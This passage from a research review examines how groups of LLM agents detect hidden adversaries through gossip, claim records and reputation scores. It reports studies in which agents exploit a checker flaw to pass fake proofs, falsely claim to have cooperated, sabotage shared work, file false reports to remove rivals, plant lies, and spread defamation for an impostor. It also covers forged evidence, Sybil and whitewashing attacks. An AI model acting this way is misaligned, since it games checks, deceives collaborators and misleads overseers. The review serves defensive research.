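Most real cases lie somewhere between the two columns. Suppose C, E and F each open the change log for themselves. The log could be misleading, in which case it misleads all three, but each could also misread it independently. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a model of this situation in which the right answer can be calculated exactly. Applied to B's case, with each report still correct 75% of the time, it gives these results for three accusations:

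| Correlation between the correctness of any two reports | Probability that B is guilty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 1 | 43% |

Even moderate dependence removes most of the value of the extra witnesses, though not all of it.

#### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. In a November 2026 study, Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 small problems, each with two sources and three reports per source. The prompt gave the reports' reliability and how dependent they were. The models estimated a probability with and without the instruction.

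When the reports from each source were in fact independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 problems, and their answers got worse. They had been nearly perfect without the instruction, but following it meant ignoring four good reports out of six, and their estimates were typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 problems but improved slightly. Claude Haiku 5.5 got worse when the reports were independent and better when they were exact copies.

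A rule against double counting can therefore make a model discard evidence, and following the rule doesn't show that the model's conclusions have improved. The best models didn't need a rule when they knew how the reports depended on each other. Agents that hear gossip usually don't know this, which is the reason to store the witness and the evidence with each claim.

#### When provenance is missing

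Without provenance, a system has to infer copying from the reports themselves. Older methods look for sources that give the same false answers, since independent sources seldom make identical mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) shows that this can be circular, because these methods decide which answers are false by looking at what most sources report. If most of the sources are copiers, the method treats their answer as true and doesn't count their agreement as evidence of copying. The paper's own method instead uses provenance, or how often agents give the same answers, whether right or wrong.

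Checking for repeated text is not enough either, because an adversary can use an LLM to reword the same accusation as often as they like. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), which studies how to add AI agents without counting their evidence twice, cites work by Lee and Kim in which differently worded passages created false corroboration and got past a filter for near-duplicates.

### True evidence, false conclusion

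A listener can check every piece of evidence and still end up with a false belief. Suppose the change log shows that B opened the results file at 14:02, and a backup shows that 12 tests were missing at 14:10. Both records are genuine, and together they suggest that B deleted the tests. But neither shows a deletion, and another agent may have opened the file at 14:05.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether accurate posts can lead LLM agents to accept a rumour. The study used 1,090 rumours from six real news events. Agents read posts that were individually accurate but had been selected and arranged to suggest the rumour, then judged whether the posts supported it. Twelve of the 14 models, from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek families, accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time.

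Hu and colleagues then tried two common safeguards. When five agents voted, the majority accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of rumours, depending on the group of models. When a separate LLM judge read the original posts and the five agents' reports, it accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. The vote failed because the five agents had read the same posts and ran on the same model, so their agreement added no independent evidence. The judge had the evidence, but it also had five confident explanations that filled the same gap.

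A claim record can help if it separates what the evidence shows from what an agent has inferred. For example, "B opened the file at 14:02" could link to the log, while "B deleted the tests" would carry the label "inferred by D". Hu and colleagues recommend passing this distinction along so that later agents do not mistake an inference for a finding.

They also tested a monitor that warns an agent when posts strongly promote a conclusion but no single post establishes it. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 29 percentage points in four models. Part of this gain may come from an "uncertain" option that agents had only with the monitor. Refusing to accept a rumour counted as correct, and 158 of the 238 claims in the test were rumours, so an agent that accepted nothing would have scored 66%. The best set of results with the monitor ranged from 68.3% to 76.8%. The monitor also found direct support for only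 38.8% of the true claims written up in the same suggestive style, partly because it doesn't detect a conclusion that follows from several posts together.

### The cost of checking

When wrongly excluding an innocent agent is as harmful as wrongly keeping an adversary, checking a claim is most valuable if suspicion is near 50%. Suppose either mistake loses the group 10 points. At 43% suspicion, A's best choice without a check is to keep B, with an expected loss of 4.3 points. At 87%, it is to exclude B, with an expected loss of 1.3 points. A check that always gave the right answer would be worth up to 4.3 points in the first case and 1.3 in the second. A group that investigates only its prime suspects will therefore often check where it helps least.

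Methods of checking also take very different amounts of time. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds on average to score a message, compared with 11.71 seconds for asking an LLM to rate it. Opening one log entry may be quicker than either, while repeating a security audit could take days.

#### Evidence that nobody may see

Some evidence can't be shared, such as a change log that contains a client's data or code that a company doesn't let outsiders read. For such cases, Chishti and colleagues suggest attestations, in which a party with access confirms the finding without releasing the files. Other agents then have to trust the attester instead of the accuser. Chishti and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy. Zero-knowledge proofs can prove a statement about data without revealing the data, but they need a lot of computation. Differential privacy protects individual records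 by adding noise, which weakens the evidence.

#### Forged records

An adversary can also forge the evidence, and LLM agents are easy to deceive this way. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that naming a privileged source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even if nothing authenticates the source. Anyone who can write the message can therefore claim the extra weight. A message containing the words "confirmed by change log, entry 417" should count as an unsupported claim until ordinary software has fetched the entry from the log itself.

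A digital signature shows who wrote an entry and whether anyone has altered it since. But it doesn't make the entry true, and if B controls the log, B can sign a false entry. Chishti and colleagues point out that whoever runs a signed log can also delete entries selectively. They propose storing the full evidence elsewhere and putting a short cryptographic fingerprint of it on a blockchain that no single party controls. If a file went missing, its fingerprint would remain. This protects an entry only from the moment somebody records its fingerprint, so the witness should do that at the time of the event, before any accusation.

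### Building a reputation from claims

Agents that keep claims and the results of checking them can also calculate a reputation from these records. In *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, Iyengar (2026) proposes basing it on conviction, the probability that independent reviewers end up agreeing with a source after seeing both the original claim and what the source says about it.

Iyengar prefers this to counting how often a source agrees with established opinion. Suppose everyone believes D is honest, and C accuses D and attaches a conclusive log. A measure of agreement with prior opinion would lower C's score. Conviction measures what reviewers think after reading the log, so C's score would rise. It also gives C a reason to make its claims self-sufficient, meaning that a reviewer can assess them without further context. The record at the start of this section would be self-sufficient,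 but "B's work has got worse" is not. Reviewers also have less to do, because checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one.

Each claim has a weight, which depends on how certain reviewers are before and after they hear from the source:

certainty = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

weight = certainty before × certainty after

Here *p* is the probability that reviewers judge the claim true. Certainty is 1 when *p* is 0 or 1, and 0 when *p* is 0.5. A source gains the weight if reviewers end up agreeing with it and loses the weight if they don't. Its reputation is the average of these gains and losses over all its claims, and ranges from −1 to 1.

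The weights have an odd consequence for accusations.

| Claim that the source supports | *p* before | *p* after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something everybody knew already | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Something everybody thought was false | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| "B is the adversary", with a conclusive log | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| The answer to an evenly disputed question | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 |

Iyengar intends the weight to suspend judgement while a question is contested. But the weight depends partly on the certainty before the source spoke, which never changes, so a source that settles an open question earns little or nothing even after everyone agrees with it. An agent that only repeated the obvious would have a reputation of 0.84, compared with 0.26 for one that only exposed adversaries. Agents could exploit this by stating the obvious, much as the attacker earned trust on note-taking tasks.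 Using only the certainty afterwards would credit the source properly but still reward obvious statements. Rewarding the change in the reviewers' opinion would address both problems.

Conviction also assumes that reviewers judge independently. If they all run on one model, or read one another's verdicts before giving their own, their agreement can be double-counted in the same way as the accusations against B.

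AgentReputation, the framework by Chishti and colleagues, records each check of an agent's work on a completed task as an "evidence event" with seven fields: the agent, the task, the type of check, the outcome, the strength of the check, the time, and an integrity field for later disputes, reversals and penalties. A client could then ask how many security audits an agent had passed under expert review, excluding any that were later overturned. The framework would use the answers to decide which agents get work, how much access they have and how strictly to check them next time.

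The two proposals fit together fairly well, since Iyengar notes that finishing a task amounts to a claim that the task is done, with the work as evidence. However, the evidence event would need a field for the original witness before it could store gossip. Its measure of strength is only a ranking, and Chishti and colleagues leave open how much more a stricter check should count. They also warn that agents and verifiers may collude to approve bad work, and suggest assigning verifiers at random.

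Like AgentReputation, conviction has no experimental results. Researchers have tested some of its parts separately, including message filters, instructions against double counting and warnings about missing support, but none of these experiments built reputations from complete claim records. A direct test would put the same adversary in two groups of LLM agents, give one group the records and the other only scores computed from the same events, and let the adversary forge some of the evidence.

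## When gossip helps to find an adversary and when it misleads

A group that pools its members' reports can miss the adversary or blame an honest agent. Because a group that accused everyone would catch every adversary, a detection rate means little without the false accusation rate, which is the share of honest agents that the group wrongly flags.

### Ten agents and one adversary

Suppose ten agents work together and one is secretly an adversary. Each agent watches the other nine. An honest observer flags the adversary with probability 0.6 and mistakenly flags any given honest agent with probability 0.1.

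The agents now share their reports, and the group flags anyone whom at least three of the nine others have reported. If the observers judge independently, the probability that the adversary gets fewer than three reports is:

0.4⁹ + 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ + 36 × 0.6² × 0.4⁷ = 0.025

The three terms are the probabilities of no reports, one report and two reports. The group therefore catches the adversary 97.5% of the time. For an honest agent, 0.1 and 0.9 replace 0.6 and 0.4, and the sum is 0.947, so the group flags a given honest agent 5.3% of the time. Both rates are better than a lone observer's.

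This assumes that the adversary reports as an honest agent would. If the adversary accuses everyone instead, each honest agent already has one report against it, and only two of the eight honest observers have to accuse it as well. That happens 18.7% of the time.

| Reports needed | Catches the adversary | Flags a given honest agent | Flags a given honest agent if the adversary accuses everyone |
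|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 61.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 22.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| 4 | 90.1% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 73.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

A small false accusation rate can still mean many false accusations, because there are nine honest agents and only one adversary. When the adversary accuses everyone and the threshold is three, the group flags an average of 1.7 honest agents, and only 37% of the agents it flags are adversaries. Raising the threshold to four increases that share to 72%.

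### What gossip needs in order to help

The calculation depends first on the reports being independent. If everyone repeats an honest first speaker, the nine reports contain only one observation and the rates return to 60% and 10%, whatever the threshold. If the group picks the first speaker at random, the adversary sometimes goes first and accuses everyone, and the rates become 54% and 18%, both worse than a lone honest observer's.

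People seem to consider whether sources are independent when they judge gossip. In the experiments in *Psychological adaptations for assessing gossip veracity* (Hess and Hagen, 2006), people found gossip more believable when it came from several sources and when those sources were independent. They found it less believable when the gossiper was competing with the target.

Most of the witnesses must also be honest, and a bare majority may not be enough. Let *h* be the share of honest agents in a large group, *p* the probability that an honest observer flags an adversary, and *q* the probability that it flags an honest agent. Suppose the adversaries accuse every honest agent and never one another. An adversary then receives reports from a share *hp* of the group, and an honest agent from a share *hq* + (1 − *h*). A threshold can separate the two only if the first share is larger:

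*hp* > *hq* + (1 − *h*), which means *h* > 1 / (1 + *p* − *q*)

A group can withstand fewer liars when its honest observers are less reliable. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.1, more than two-thirds of the group must be honest. If honest observers never made mistakes, just over half would be enough, which is close to the point where slanderers overwhelmed the ratings in Chard and colleagues' Cairn simulations.

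The right threshold depends on the number of liars, which the group usually doesn't know. If three of the ten agents are colluding adversaries, a threshold of three automatically flags every honest agent. A threshold of five flags only 11.4% of honest agents but catches each adversary only 42% of the time.

### Catching defectors and raising cooperation

Experiments on gossip often measure cooperation instead of detection, but better detection can lower cooperation. Suppose one of nine agents in the donation game always refuses to give, and each agent is the donor four times and the recipient four times. If the other eight don't detect the defector and always give, 32 of the 36 decisions are gifts, a cooperation rate of 89%. If they identify the defector and never give to it, 28 decisions are gifts, and the rate falls to 78%.

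Payoffs are a better measure. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the defector's total falls from 20 to 0 once the others refuse it, while the other agents' average total rises from 13.5 to 14.

Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN, their public gossip log for LLM agents, against a greedy agent that always defected and never sent messages. The other agents cooperated with it less and less as its encounters accumulated and bad reports about it spread.

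In a harder test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most of the eight models, regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues explain that capable agents cross-checked the public reports, discounted false criticism and stopped helping the attackers.

The small number of attackers may also have made them easier to identify. In a nine-agent donation game with two attackers, each attacker refuses four recipients, at most one of whom is its accomplice, so at least three of the four reports about it should be complaints. An honest agent that gives four times can receive at most two false complaints, one from each attacker. Two colluders would therefore have little chance of outweighing the honest reports, and a test with four or five would be more demanding.

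Zhu and colleagues also let donors describe their own actions, truthfully or not. Strong reasoning models cooperated and reported honestly at high rates. Weaker models sometimes defected and claimed to have cooperated, which eventually lowered their payoffs.

These results are good evidence that gossip can limit what defectors gain, but they include neither a detection rate nor a false accusation rate. Regular agents could earn more than the attackers even if they wrongly refused half of their honest partners, as long as they refused the attackers nearly every time.

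### Whistleblowers without powers

In a Google DeepMind experiment, LLM agents exposed cheating that nobody had planted. Clark summarises the paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, in *Import AI 472*. The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and told them their proofs must be genuine. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every accepted proof.

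After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The trick spread through the library and private messages, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 problems past the checker.

| Response to the trick | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used it | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and raised the alarm | 24% |
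| Never noticed it | 62% |

The whistleblowers warned their peers, posted on the public board, reported the flaw to the organisers and suggested fixes. They outnumbered the cheats and had strong evidence, since anyone could open the fake proofs in the library. But they couldn't stop the cheating, because nobody was monitoring the feedback channel and agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it or penalise its author.

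Gossip therefore helped some agents find the cheats but did not help the group act. The same communication spread the trick, and most agents missed both the trick and the warnings about it. Clark gives no figure for false accusations, so it is unclear how accurate the whistleblowers were overall.

A much smaller experiment suggests that detection depends on what the other agents can check. In the blog post *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, six agents running on GPT-5.1 Codex mini worked together on a scientific study, and in six of eleven runs one of them had secret instructions that distorted the results. Its teammates could catch corrupted raw data by reading the code or recalculating the numbers. They had more trouble when the saboteur controlled the analysis and presented its distortions as a documented method. The other five runs had no saboteur, but the post doesn't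 report how often agents in those runs accused an innocent teammate.

### When adversaries make the accusations

An adversary with access to a reporting system can use it against honest agents. In July 2026, Ye and Steinhardt tested this in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* with groups of LLM agents, half of them bad. Most of the tests used Qwen3-Next-80B. The researchers trained some of the bad agents on bad advice and insecure code, and instructed others to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system.

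The agents competed to market products on social media, to provide the better chatbot, or to catch fish from a shared lake. They could report anyone who broke the rules. In the first version, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the game, equivalent to a threshold of one.

In the marketing and chatbot games, this removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. The bad agents created by training filed a much larger share of false reports than good agents did, although their training did not involve reports. Some of them reasoned explicitly that a report could eliminate a competitor.

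The same agents filed mostly accurate reports in the fishing game. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that incentives explain the difference. A marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not that competitor has broken a rule. In the fishing game, an agent that takes too many fish harms everyone else, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real culprit. But this incentive didn't always keep reports truthful, since bad agents instructed to win aggressively filed many false ones there too.

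Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its whole history, with penalties that grew for repeated false reports. Their best design removed bad agents at the same rate as the single-report rule but removed half as many good ones.

An LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, decided which agents had broken the rules. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents, and its errors were mostly missed violations. Some true reports may therefore have been counted as false, which would make the count of false reports slightly too high.

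#### Framing an honest agent

*Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a saboteur that tried to shift the blame onto a particular agent. Six agents running on the same LLM negotiated a budget of $50,000 over twelve rounds. The same LLM then read the transcript and tried to name the saboteur. It was right in all 15 runs where the saboteur blatantly contradicted itself, but in only 5 of the 15 where the saboteur planted text that framed an honest agent. If it named somebody every time, it accused an honest agent in the other ten.

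A second method checked how consistent each agent's own statements were and collected the results in a "trust matrix". It found the saboteur in all 15 runs with planted text, because nothing the saboteur wrote could change the results for the agent it framed. The paper notes that its authors designed the scenarios themselves and that an LLM judge with the same consistency check would do as well.

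Judging agents only by their own statements prevents this kind of framing, but it also discards gossip from honest witnesses. It would not help against an adversary that altered a file and kept its statements consistent.

### An innocent agent in the AI Village

Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which LLM agents unanimously blamed the wrong agent. The game took place in the AI Village, an online project where agents have their own computers, a persistent memory and a group chat. The post is undated, but Claude Opus 4.6 took part, so the game was played in 2026.

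Twelve agents built a computer game together. At the start of each day, each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a 1 was a saboteur for that day. A saboteur had to slip a reference to an egg into the game without getting caught. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote a suspect out until the next day.

GPT-5 was never a saboteur, but it had technical problems and was rather quiet on the first day, which made the other agents suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur and claimed to have found the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces in one of GPT-5's scripts. Every other agent went along with DeepSeek, and GPT-5 apologised.

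| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Caught as saboteurs | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 |
| Got an egg into the game undetected | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Innocent but voted out unanimously | GPT-5 |

Tekofsky mentions other false accusations without counting them, so the game gives no false accusation rate. The catches also overstate how well the agents detect saboteurs, because Haiku announced its plan in the group chat. The two successful saboteurs failed on their first attempts. Opus 4.6 eventually hid an egg as a visual shape, which the other agents' text scanners could not find.

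GPT-5's case lacked several of the conditions for useful gossip. The agents' suspicions had a common cause, GPT-5's silence on the first day, so they were not independent even before DeepSeek spoke. Suppose an honest agent behaves oddly enough that each of nine observers flags it with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. With a threshold of three flags, the group would flag it 77% of the time, even if nobody lied or copied anyone else. Tekofsky notes that clumsy agents looked like saboteurs to more competent ones, so this may be a common problem.

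The silence was also poor evidence, because the agents drew new roles every day, much as the Avalon players did for every game.

The others could check DeepSeek's claim about blank spaces in the script, but confirming it would not have been enough to establish guilt. They also needed to ask how likely DeepSeek was to find such a pattern in an innocent agent's script. If a determined accuser could find one in almost any long script, then by Bayes' rule finding one leaves the odds of guilt unchanged.

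*POIROT* (2026), a system for working out which agent caused a team's failure, partly addresses this problem. Each agent first reports on itself and its peers, quoting evidence for any anomaly. The agents then see which suspects several peers have flagged, and question one another before they vote. Collecting the first reports before showing the tally makes it harder for one confident accuser to lead the rest. But the tally counts how many agents flagged a suspect rather than how many separate pieces of evidence they found.

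### False testimony after the witness leaves

In the AI Village, an agent made a false accusation that it apparently believed. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of a deliberate lie. In this August 2026 experiment, five LLM agents had to work out where an object ended up after several moves. Each had seen only part of the story, but together they had enough information.

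In one story, a turnip moves from a pantry to a box, then to a bottle, then back to the pantry. Hannah and Lucas both see the last move. Both report it in the honest version, but in the deceptive version Hannah claims that the turnip later went back to the bottle.

Yan and colleagues tested 120 such stories, each with and without the lie, on groups of agents using GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Grok 4.5. They didn't count the agent in Hannah's position, so a majority meant three of the other four.

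| Final majority | All honest | One liar |
|---|---|---|
| True location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| False location | Rare | About 43% |
| No agreed location | Most of the rest | About 43% |

About 85% of this gap in finding the true location was already present after the agents had read the testimony but before they discussed it as a group. Discussion then reinforced whatever the early evidence suggested. It raised the share of correct majorities by 10.8 percentage points in honest groups and the share of false majorities by 15.8 points in groups with a liar.

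The other agents mentioned the honest witness's testimony and the liar's at similar rates, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's location and 25.4% endorsed the true one.

Part of this preference may be reasonable, because Lucas's report that the turnip went to the pantry is compatible with Hannah's claim that it moved again later. An agent that believed both witnesses would choose the bottle. Lies that invented a later move did the most damage, and groups recovered best when the liar instead misdated an old report. These results fit the idea that a lie works well when no honest testimony directly contradicts it.

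#### The lie without the liar

Yan and colleagues then ran the same 120 stories with GPT-5.5 and removed the agent in Hannah's position before the discussion. The other four agents found the true location in 93 runs when this agent left without giving any useful testimony, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony before leaving.

In the last round, 273 of the 480 remaining agents still referred to the false testimony, and 197 endorsed the location it gave. The liar's continued presence helped the testimony spread but had only a limited effect on the outcome.

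Excluding a dishonest witness or lowering its reputation is therefore not enough if other agents are already repeating its claim. The group also has to withdraw everything based on that claim.

#### Observers who doubt everyone

Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the moves. When the observers only read the discussion, they reached the true conclusion about as often as the participants (32 runs versus 31) but the false one much less often (18 versus 51). When they joined the discussion, false majorities across the whole group fell by 90%, but true majorities also fell.

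The observers thus made the group more cautious without making it better informed. In a search for an adversary, this would be like raising the threshold for excluding an agent, so the group would exclude fewer honest agents but also catch fewer adversaries. That would be worthwhile if wrongful exclusion did serious harm and the group could safely wait for more evidence.

The agents in this study had to find an object, not the liar, so the results don't measure how often agents detect a liar or falsely accuse an honest agent. But the same kind of testimony could frame an agent. If Hannah said that B had opened a results file after Lucas left the room, Lucas could not contradict her.

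*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which someone impersonated an LLM agent's owner, invented an emergency and told the agent to spread a defamatory claim about a person. The agent emailed its entire mailing list and others, and tried to publish a post on Moltbook. Recipients saw a message from the agent, not the impostor, so even a reader who knew the agent to be honest could have been misled.

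### Noisy and malicious gossip in simulations without LLMs

Researchers studied unreliable gossip in simulations long before LLM agents existed. The simulated agents followed fixed rules and could not question a witness or read a log, so the results may not hold for LLMs.

Fonseca and Peters (2017) cite simulations in which less accurate gossip made it less profitable to choose partners by reputation. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023) cites Giardini and Vilone's finding that noise in gossip kept cooperators from identifying defectors. Their result is more relevant to finding an adversary because it concerns identification as well as the overall level of cooperation.

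The 2023 paper's own simulation had 200 agents that met in random pairs for 10,000 rounds and gossiped about their recent partners. The agents started with about a 50% chance of cooperating. Gossip was always truthful in some populations, while in others every agent always claimed that its partner had defected.

The simulation compared listeners who believed everyone, listeners who let a gossiper's perceived motive change how willing they were to cooperate with it, and listeners who kept a separate reputation for a gossiper's reliability as a source. The table shows what happened to cooperation when listeners correctly recognised the gossipers' motives (recognising motives makes no difference to listeners who believe everyone).

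| How listeners treat gossipers | Truthful gossip | Always-negative gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Believe everyone | Stays near the initial level | Collapses |
| Use one reputation for everything | Rises to 100% | Collapses |
| Rate them separately as sources | Stays near the initial level | Stays near the initial level |

When each agent had a single reputation covering both gossip and cooperation, listeners refused to cooperate with slanderers, even those that were good partners. Cooperation then collapsed, although the listeners had correctly identified the slander. When the two reputations were separate, listeners ignored the slander and relied on their own encounters. This protection failed when they mistook slander for honest gossip.

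Keeping separate reputations for gossip and for work would suit a group whose members sometimes gossip unfairly but do good work. It would suit a group with a secret adversary less well, because the adversary's false accusations are also a reason to check its work.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare shared scores, private trust in individual claims, and gossip on the same hidden-adversary task. The closest studies each cover part of this comparison.

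Wu and Silva compared private opinions, local gossip and population-wide gossip among reinforcement learning agents. They measured cooperation and resource use, and did not plant an adversary among the agents. Sarker and colleagues gave LLM agents a hidden adversary to detect during negotiations, but each agent kept its own trust scores and there was no separate gossip channel.

*DART* (2026) tested a shared reputation system on 19 honest agents and three malicious ones. The system took two rounds to isolate an agent that corrupted all of its work and 20 rounds to isolate one that corrupted 60%. These times are useful for comparing attacks. But a system can isolate agents quickly by acting on weak evidence, so a comparison of designs would also need to count the honest agents each one isolates in the same period.

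It would also need at least 48 games per design to tell a false accusation rate of 5% from one of 10%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, that comparison requires about 430 honest agents per design, and each game has nine. The real number of games would be higher, because agents in the same game hear the same gossip and their results are not independent.

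## Whether an LLM agent can carry a reputation

Scores, gossip and claim records all depend on a name continuing to refer to the same agent. But an LLM agent consists of a model, written instructions (the prompt), tools, stored memory and the software that connects them, and its operator can replace any of these parts without changing the name. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation therefore cannot govern such agents.

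### The argument

Hu and colleagues describe reputation as a loop. Others observe what an agent does, form an assessment, and offer it more or less work as a result, which gives the agent a reason to behave well. They list eight conditions for this loop, including memory, repeated dealings and observers who can see what happened. The core of their argument rests on three premises:

1. A record predicts an agent's conduct only if its behaviour is continuous.
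2. A record disciplines an agent only if the agent responds to sanctions, such as losing work.
3. A record is worth protecting only if a new identity is costly.

They then argue that LLM agents fail all three. Changing any part of the agent can change its behaviour, and they cite a study in which assigning a model a different persona made its output up to six times more toxic. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a penalty does not change the model itself. An operator can also replace an agent that has a bad reputation with an identical copy in seconds.

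Hu and colleagues compare this to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several identities. Courts have never settled which identity is responsible for what. They conclude that controls set in advance should replace reputation. Cryptographic proofs would show which parts an agent is running, monitors would watch what it does, and software would stop it if it broke the rules.

The first premise is weaker than it may look, because continuity doesn't require identical output. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, the draft Ethereum standard for agent registries, a developer objected that ratings would mislead because an agent's outputs never match its earlier ones. But if an agent gets 90% of translations right, its record is still useful to a client who can't predict which ones will be wrong, as long as that rate doesn't change.

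Hu and colleagues go further on the second premise and say that the agent must experience the damage as a loss, much as people feel exclusion as pain. In their view, a company protects its brand, though it feels nothing itself, because the people behind it bear the loss. But the same is true of an agent whose operator lives off its earnings, so a sanction need only reach someone who can change the agent's behaviour.

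### Four cases

Suppose agent B has translated 90 of 100 contracts correctly, and its operator then upgrades the model. The old record may still be evidence of how well B translates, because the prompt and tools are the same and the new model may resemble the old one. A client could give the old evidence less weight, as Xia and Wang did with evidence from related skills. The table shows B's Beta score if the new model is bad at the work.

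| How the client treats the old record | Score after the upgrade | Score after five failures |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all of it | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Counts it at 10% | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Discards it | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Discounting B's earlier record lets new evidence quickly outweigh it while still counting some of B's history. If clients discard the record instead, B's operator has a reason to leave a security flaw unfixed, because fixing it would erase B's whole history. Either way, the client has to know about the upgrade, and Hu and colleagues note that providers often update models without notice.

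Now suppose the operator runs two copies of B with different prompts. One is instructed to report every failure, and the other to present all work as finished. If the first reports honestly on 96% of jobs and the second on 40%, and they split the work equally under one name, B's record shows 68% honest reporting, which is wrong for both. Giving each copy its own name would fix this. The first copy's record would then be some evidence of the second's ability, because they run on the same model, but very little evidence of its honesty. Many agents are in a similar position. Hu and colleagues cite an index in which most agents rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

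If the operator **wipes B's memory**, other agents still remember what B did, and their records still help predict B's conduct if that conduct came from its model and prompt. But B loses anything it learned from being sanctioned. Hu and colleagues imagine a "virtual jail", where an agent reads in its context that it has been punished. The agent may write remorsefully about its misconduct, but the lesson disappears when the context is reset. The operator could preserve the lesson by adding it to the prompt, but then the operator has learned from the sanction, rather than B. A wipe can also improve an agent, for example by removing false memories that an attacker planted.

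Finally, the operator might **discard B after a scandal and launch a new agent** with the same model, prompt and tools. The new agent would behave as B did, so B's record would predict its behaviour well if anyone could connect the two. This is the reverse of an upgrade, where the name stays the same and the behaviour changes. Checking an agent's parts helps with upgrades, but it will not necessarily expose a relaunch, because many unrelated agents may use the same parts.

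### Whitewashing and Sybil attacks

Whitewashing means abandoning a bad record and returning under a new name. It lets an agent escape any score lower than a newcomer's. If newcomers start at 0.5, an agent with a score of 0.18 can return to 0.5 at once by taking a new name. In Cairn, where ratings fade, an agent that kept its old name would need about 12 days to look like a newcomer again.

A community can make whitewashing less worthwhile by treating newcomers worse, for example by giving them only small jobs at first, but this also disadvantages honest newcomers. Hu and colleagues cite a 2001 proof by Friedman and Resnick that when newcomers can enter freely, no equilibrium does better than one that treats them this way. LLM agents may not treat newcomers worse unless told to. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), which is based on 3.3 million model calls, found that a newcomer to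 a group of capable agents meets no hostility and starts without a record, which gives a whitewasher the fresh start it needs.

Whitewashing harms private reputations because a victim cannot recognise B under a new name, but it harms shared reputations more. In the market of 100 agents described earlier, sharing the first victim's verdict reduced the number of agents B could cheat from 99 to 1. If B can change its name at will, it can go on cheating strangers, and the shared record loses most of its advantage over private ones.

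In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many different ones. This does the most damage to shared scores that average everyone's ratings. Suppose 20 real clients give agent B an average rating of 0.3, and B's operator then creates 80 fake clients that each give it a 1. The average rises to 0.86. An agent that relies only on its own encounters with B is unaffected, and one that traces each claim to its evidence is fairly safe.

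Hu and colleagues also cite a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation function can be safe from Sybil attacks if it treats all agents alike. The proof doesn't rule out systems that treat some agents differently, such as EigenTrust, but someone has to choose EigenTrust's permanently trusted peers.

### Making a reputation stick

The simplest reply to Hu and colleagues is to attach the reputation to the operator. The operator then gains nothing by relaunching B under a new name, and the record continues through an upgrade. But an operator's reputation is an imprecise guide to any one agent if the operator runs 1,000 of varying quality, and an operator can also whitewash by setting up a new company.

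Hu and colleagues accept that today's commercial services have identifiable operators who can bear the consequences. They expect this arrangement to break down as agents delegate to other agents, leaving people to take the blame for systems they barely control. For agents that nobody owns, they expect it to fail entirely. Their conclusion depends partly on a forecast about which agents will become common. If an agent has a known operator, their argument is a good reason to attach its reputation to something else, but not to give up on reputation.

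#### Recording the parts

A registry could also record the version of each component. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, service address, model or software version, payment authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. Zhang and colleagues, who simulated separate EigenTrust scores for each topic, propose BAID, a method meant to prevent an operator from secretly replacing an agent's code. It links the code to the responsible user and the agent's blockchain identity. Their evidence so far comes from a prototype that measures the overhead of the checks, not from a working network under attack.

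It is hard to decide which changes to an agent should reset its record. Its memory may change after every encounter, so if any change triggers a reset, no record can build up. Hu and colleagues propose a reset whenever the model, prompt, tools or memory changes, and acknowledge that the right level of detail is an open problem. Their proposal weakens their claim that reputation is inapplicable to LLM agents, because a reset makes sense only if the record was informative while those parts stayed the same.

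#### Deposits

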